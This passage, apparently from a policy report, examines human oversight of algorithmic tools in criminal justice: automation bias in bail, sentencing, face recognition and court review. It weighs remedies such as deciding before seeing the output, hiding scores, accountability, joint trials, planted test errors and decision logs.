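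One reply is that the evidence against human overseers is less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. The commissioner in Dane County did better than the score alone, a tenth of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, and specialist passport examiners far outperformed ordinary reviewers. These results support choosing and testing overseers carefully, which is compatible with Green's proposal, but they do not justify assuming that any trained official will oversee a tool well.

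Johann Laux gives a more constructive reply in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and argues for keeping them but designing institutions with other controls to check them. His approach differs from Green's mainly in emphasis, and it too depends on evidence about which controls work.

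Another objection is that people want a human judge for reasons besides accuracy. A defendant can address a judge, demand an explanation and hold someone responsible. Green's argument does not refute these reasons. They justify having a person decide, but not telling the public that the person will catch the software's errors.

Public approval is the weaker half of the proposal. It makes somebody answerable for adopting a tool, but the requirement for evidence would do more to prevent a bad choice. Kentucky's legislature voted for the state's bail recommendation and Virginia's lawmakers backed a sentencing score, yet neither policy worked as its supporters had hoped. Requiring evidence would cost money and delay useful tools. A small police force could hardly run its own experiments, but several forces could share a study if their officers worked under similar conditions.

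### Federal guidance in the United States

American federal policy contains part of what Green asks for. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) describes a White House memorandum of March 2024 that required federal agencies to assess the impact of AI, test it in real-world conditions, obtain independent evaluation and monitor it in use. The memorandum defined AI broadly and treated no system as "too simple to qualify", so it would include the points-based tools that may fall outside the EU's Act. This matters because the department found that AI in criminal justice still consisted mostly of conventional statistics.

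The department wrote its report under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In April 2025, the White House replaced the 2024 memorandum with M-25-21. The new memorandum kept several of the safeguards for "high-impact" AI, a category presumed to include many law enforcement uses. Agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide for human oversight, though senior officials could grant waivers. The tests had to reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency could reasonably meet that requirement by testing its staff and the tool together, but the memorandum did not expressly require agencies to measure joint performance.

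These memoranda cover federal agencies, including the prison service, which must by law assess the risk of nearly every federal prisoner. They do not bind federal judges, who have their own interim guidance on AI, the state courts that set bail in Kentucky and sentenced Loomis, or the local police who arrested Robert Dillon. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan argue in *Judging Risk* that American criminal justice, unlike other areas of law, lacks basic regulations on risk assessment, including standards for how judges should review it. A state judge may therefore have almost no guidance on how much a score of eight out of ten should affect a sentence, despite having to follow detailed rules on what evidence a jury can hear.

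## Ways to reduce over-reliance and how well they work

A remedy that stops officials from following wrong outputs may also lead them to reject correct ones. Suppose a tool is wrong in 210 of 1,000 cases, and a warning leads officials to correct 20 more of those errors but to overrule 30 more of the 790 correct outputs. Over-reliance has fallen, but the officials make ten more mistakes. *Beyond Recommender* (2024), which compared different roles for an AI system, found that casting the system as a devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

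Researchers have tested most remedies on lay people or students, and some of the best evidence comes from medicine and aviation.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Officials who record their own judgment before seeing a tool's output may be less inclined to treat that output as a starting point. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 150 lay people in Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last case, a supposed AI system gave the opposite of what the statements indicated. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other saw it first.

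| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's assessment off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first helped only until participants saw the AI's wrong assessment. Of the 74 who judged first, 49 were correct before seeing it and 32 afterwards, and the remaining difference between the groups was small enough to be chance. Of the 42 who ended up wrong, only ten adopted the AI's answer. The other 32 chose "medium", although the statements pointed clearly one way. A second experiment, with 260 lay people and easier cases, gave a similar result. In the three cases with a wrong assessment, 31.3% of those who judged first ended up right every time, compared with 29.5% of the others.

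Ben Green and Yiling Chen got a more encouraging result in an experiment that Agudo and colleagues cite. Lay people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they recorded a prediction before seeing the tool's. The final screen in Agudo's experiment may explain part of the difference. Participants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment, which made it the starting point again, even for those who had already reached a sound judgment.

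A persuasive explanation can also undo the benefit of deciding first. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) let people decide, then explained why the AI's choice was better than theirs. These people over-relied on the AI about as much as those who received an ordinary explanation. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the official make the decision, the software provide a second opinion, and another person settle disagreements.

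### Hiding scores and ordering the evidence

Shuffling the candidate list from a fingerprint or face search, and telling examiners it has been shuffled, removes their reason to favour the top candidate. Hiding the scores removes another cue, but rank and score are also informative. An examiner with 243 shuffled candidates has to give all of them equal attention, and reviewers make more errors as lists grow.

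Stewart and Kukucka would also hide personal details. In their task with random biographies, 51.2% of the 84 lay people who accused someone chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, and 26.2% chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time. If an agency wants examiners to see scores, they propose revealing the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision, and documenting any change to that decision. A second examiner who does not know the first one's answer should then check the work.

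These proposals draw on linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which examiners study the evidence before they see anything about a suspect. A fingerprint examiner marks the details visible in the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. Otherwise the examiner may "find" details in a smudge because the suspect's print has them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because of such circular reasoning in the case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom it wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings.

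An expanded version covers other kinds of expert decision. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts using it see only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A bail judge could similarly hear the facts and the lawyers' arguments before a clerk hands over the tool's score.

The evidence for unmasking is largely indirect. Experiments have shown that irrelevant context changes experts' judgments, so withholding it should help. But unmasking cannot make a blurred image of a face clearer, and Agudo's results suggest that a wrong output shown late can still damage a sound judgment.

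### Explanations and stated uncertainty

Explanations can help people notice a tool's mistakes, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. In an exploratory analysis in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), over-reliance fell to 0% when the explanation made the AI's error obvious, and was higher with written explanations or highlighting. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations in medicine do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

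These findings support explanations that make a tool's output quicker to check. A link to the relevant line of a police report helps an official look for mistakes, while a paragraph about the model's reasoning adds more text that the official might believe without checking.

Software can also present evidence on the options without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this "evaluative" approach with people choosing which legal provision applied to reports of illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people given evaluative help chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people given a conventional explanation.

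Numbers meant to convey uncertainty have worked less well. In *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) showed people how dissimilar the software rated two faces. When the software's label was wrong, the rating did not help them adjust their trust or affect their decisions. Such a rating is hard to use without knowing how often pairs with that rating show the same person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* suggests that software give users a simpler warning when a picture is too poor for a reliable search.

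### Training, warnings and experience

Skitka's project for NASA also tested training and teamwork in simulated flights. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which is a reason to doubt that a second reviewer will fix the problem.

General warnings can do harm if the tool is accurate. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 participants compared faces with help from a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Those who trusted the system more improved more, but on average participants still did worse than the system alone. A course that made such people more suspicious would probably lower their accuracy. Officials need to know where their tool goes wrong, such as on old photographs or incomplete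 questionnaires.

Experience seems to offer partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Ng found that face-matching professionals, like novices, did worse when the advice was wrong.

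In education, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people recruited online. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its answer, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and lay people 75.5%. Experiments on lay people may therefore exaggerate over-reliance among practitioners, but practitioners clearly over-rely on AI too.

Stewart and Kukucka point out that practice improves accuracy only if people learn whether they were right. They also cite a report that just 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Specialist review and written warnings also have limits. In New York, a dedicated police unit reviews face matches and tells investigators to treat them only as leads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, police still wrongly arrested Trevis Williams. The victim had picked his photograph, even though she had first described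 a man eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter.

### Making the decider answerable

The evidence on accountability as a remedy comes from aviation. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues reported that students in simulated flights showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance.

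*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so an employer cannot assume that telling staff they are accountable will have the same effect.

Holding judges answerable for bad outcomes could make them defer to the tool more. Kentucky's judges seem to have followed the state's recommendation partly because it protected them from blame. A court could instead examine how judges reached a random sample of decisions, whether or not anything went wrong afterward. That would reward judges for checking the tool's output even when it turned out to be right.

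### More time and smaller caseloads

In *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure* (2023), 56 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave their own answer, and then saw a face recognition system's answer. Shorter times did not significantly reduce overall accuracy, but they did reduce accuracy on pairs of different people, where a mistake in a police search could lead to a wrongful arrest. Participants often followed the system when it was wrong, even though they had already answered on their own.

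Officials usually have minutes to review a case, but the file may be long. The Superior Court of Los Angeles reviews up to 30,000 requests a year in debt cases for default judgments, which are rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request for more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, found that the files average 55 pages, which leaves 4.4 seconds per page.

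An audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, 10% awarded the plaintiff too much money, and 32% contained errors that needed amendment before judgment. Nobody can check a dozen requirements carefully in the time now spent on each case, though the audit does not prove that haste caused these mistakes. Spending six more minutes on each case would take up to 3,000 staff hours a year.

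Some outputs take so long to check that officials would not have time even with the smallest realistic caseload. Public defenders may now receive twelve video streams of an incident where they once had one, and checking an AI system's review of them could mean watching hours of footage. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) observes that this would defeat the purpose of using AI.

### Reasons for overrides or for every decision

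When officials must give reasons only for overriding a tool, agreeing with it is easier, and an official with a mild doubt may let the output stand to avoid the paperwork. Catalonia's prisons go further by requiring a second person to approve any change to a rating from RisCanvi, software that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

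The approval rule may suppress overrides, but the low figure does not prove it, since officials may have had other reasons to agree. Kentucky's judges also had to give a reason for overriding, but they could do so in a few words over the telephone. This evidently did not deter them, since they overrode most recommendations for lenient bail. The effort an override takes probably matters more than whether there is a rule.

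If officials must give reasons for every decision, not only for overrides, agreeing with the tool no longer saves them work. But this rule takes more time and encourages stock phrases such as "consistent with the assessment". Officials can also compose a reason after reading the output and come to believe it. Asking them to name the most important fact in the file, in one sentence, before they see the output would avoid stock phrases and reasons composed afterwards, and would take little extra time. An agency could test this by randomly assigning officials to either the new rule or its existing one. It should measure the accuracy of their decisions as well as the number of overrides.

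### A trial before adoption

Worledge and colleagues show how to test a person and a tool together. They built an assistant that used a language model to check default judgment requests and linked each recommendation to a passage or table in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. The researchers had already established the right answers.

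| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by about a quarter. It helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact, because they could check a cited passage faster than they could find the fact themselves.

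To measure over-reliance, the researchers looked for cases that students got right without the assistant but wrong when it gave them a wrong recommendation. They found a few for most requirements, but students caught most of the assistant's errors, and the gains from its correct recommendations were larger than these losses. Missed defects and wrongly rejected requests also need to be counted separately. For the debtor's address, students caught 12 of 19 defects with the assistant and 13 without it, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer valid requests.

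The students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, while court staff have four minutes and no standard checklist but know the work better. The court would therefore need to repeat the trial with its own staff before relying on the result.

A medical trial shows why testing the tool alone would not be enough. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who had a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

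An agency could test first on invented or closed cases, which puts nobody at risk, and then randomise real cases, as Dane County did with its bail score. Green proposes requiring such evidence before adoption.

### Planting errors in routine work

A trial measures performance at the start, when staff are alert and know they are being watched. To find out whether they still check the tool's outputs a year later, an agency can plant some that it knows are wrong. It could use Skitka's flight experiment, which included 12 faulty prompts, as a template.

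For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka propose adding people known to be innocent, such as lookalikes who died before the crime, to candidate lists. An examiner who picks one of them has certainly made a mistake, whereas a wrong choice in ordinary casework may look like a success until someone proves an alibi.

Planting errors also requires fewer cases than waiting for them to occur. If a tool errs in 2% of cases, an agency would have to follow about 10,000 routine cases to observe 200 responses to a wrong output. It could observe the same number by giving twenty officials ten planted errors each. The agency should also plant difficult but correct outputs, because otherwise staff could pass the test by rejecting everything unusual.

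Supervisors can test whether officials catch errors by planting false scores in closed files, or in test cases that they intercept before anyone acts on them. No one should plant false scores in a live bail hearing. Supervisors should also be slow to judge individuals on the results, because an official who catches 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 48% to 85%.

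### What a decision log must contain

A log covers all of an official's work, not just the sample tested with planted errors. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had no procedure for tracking false face recognition alerts or how employees responded to them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Staff in hundreds of its stores followed, confronted or searched customers because of alerts. The federation recommends audit trails of every search and its outcome, but judging whether an official was right to defer to a tool requires more detail.

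| Entry | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The official's own judgment, time-stamped before the output appears | Whether the output changed the decision |
| The output as displayed, with its inputs and software version | What the official saw, including other candidates |
| The documents the official opened, and when | Whether the official looked at contrary evidence |
| The final decision and the reason | What the official thought decisive |
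| The official's identity and the affected person's group | Whether patterns differ between officials or groups |
| The right answer, if later established, and its source | Whether following the tool was a mistake |

Agencies are most likely to lack the first entry, and without it nobody can measure reliance as Guo and colleagues define it. The last entry is just as necessary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

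Suppose two officials each have 200 logged cases in which their first judgment differed from a tool's yes-or-no output. For each official, the tool was right in 120 of those cases, and the official followed it 120 times.

| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool when it was right | 100 of 120 | 72 of 120 |
| Followed the tool when it was wrong | 20 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
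| Correct final decisions | 160 of 200 | 104 of 200 |

The first official could usually tell whether the tool was right, but the second followed it 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong, and would have done better by always following it. Their logs would look the same to anyone who didn't have the right answers.

Acceptance rates are still useful as a warning sign. A supervisor might look into an official who accepts 99% of outputs when colleagues with similar cases accept 85%, or one who accepts high-risk flags more often for one ethnic group. The supervisor should count high-risk and low-risk outputs separately, because a tool that rates most people as low risk can produce a high overall acceptance rate by itself. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because officials could meet it by overriding at random.

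Recording a first judgment in every case may take too long. An agency could require it in a random tenth of cases, chosen before the output appears.

### Right answers, costs and independent testers

Even factual questions can take a long time to settle. In the Los Angeles study, three trained assistants reviewed each case, taking 14.1 minutes each, so 188 cases took about 130 hours. Two reviewers working separately agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement, and the researchers used the majority view of the three. Courts could check quotations in the same way, and police forces could check face matches, where a document or an alibi may settle the matter.

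Over-reliance is harder to measure in bail decisions because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A court would need random assignment or comparisons between lenient and strict judges. Sentencing may have no right answer, but a court can still measure a score's influence by giving judges the same hypothetical file with different, randomly chosen scores. If sentences rise with the scores, the scores have affected them.

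Vendors have an interest in good results, and so do agencies that have already bought the product. Many other agencies lack the expertise to run such tests, as Wroblewski warns, so a university or public research body could run one study for several of them. The Los Angeles team combined legal and technical expertise with help from court staff, but it tested an assistant it had designed, so a separate group should repeat the trial.

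Outside testers also need access to the data, which Eticas never got for its audit of VioGén. An agency can avoid that problem if its purchase contract gives testers access to the logs and permission to publish the results.
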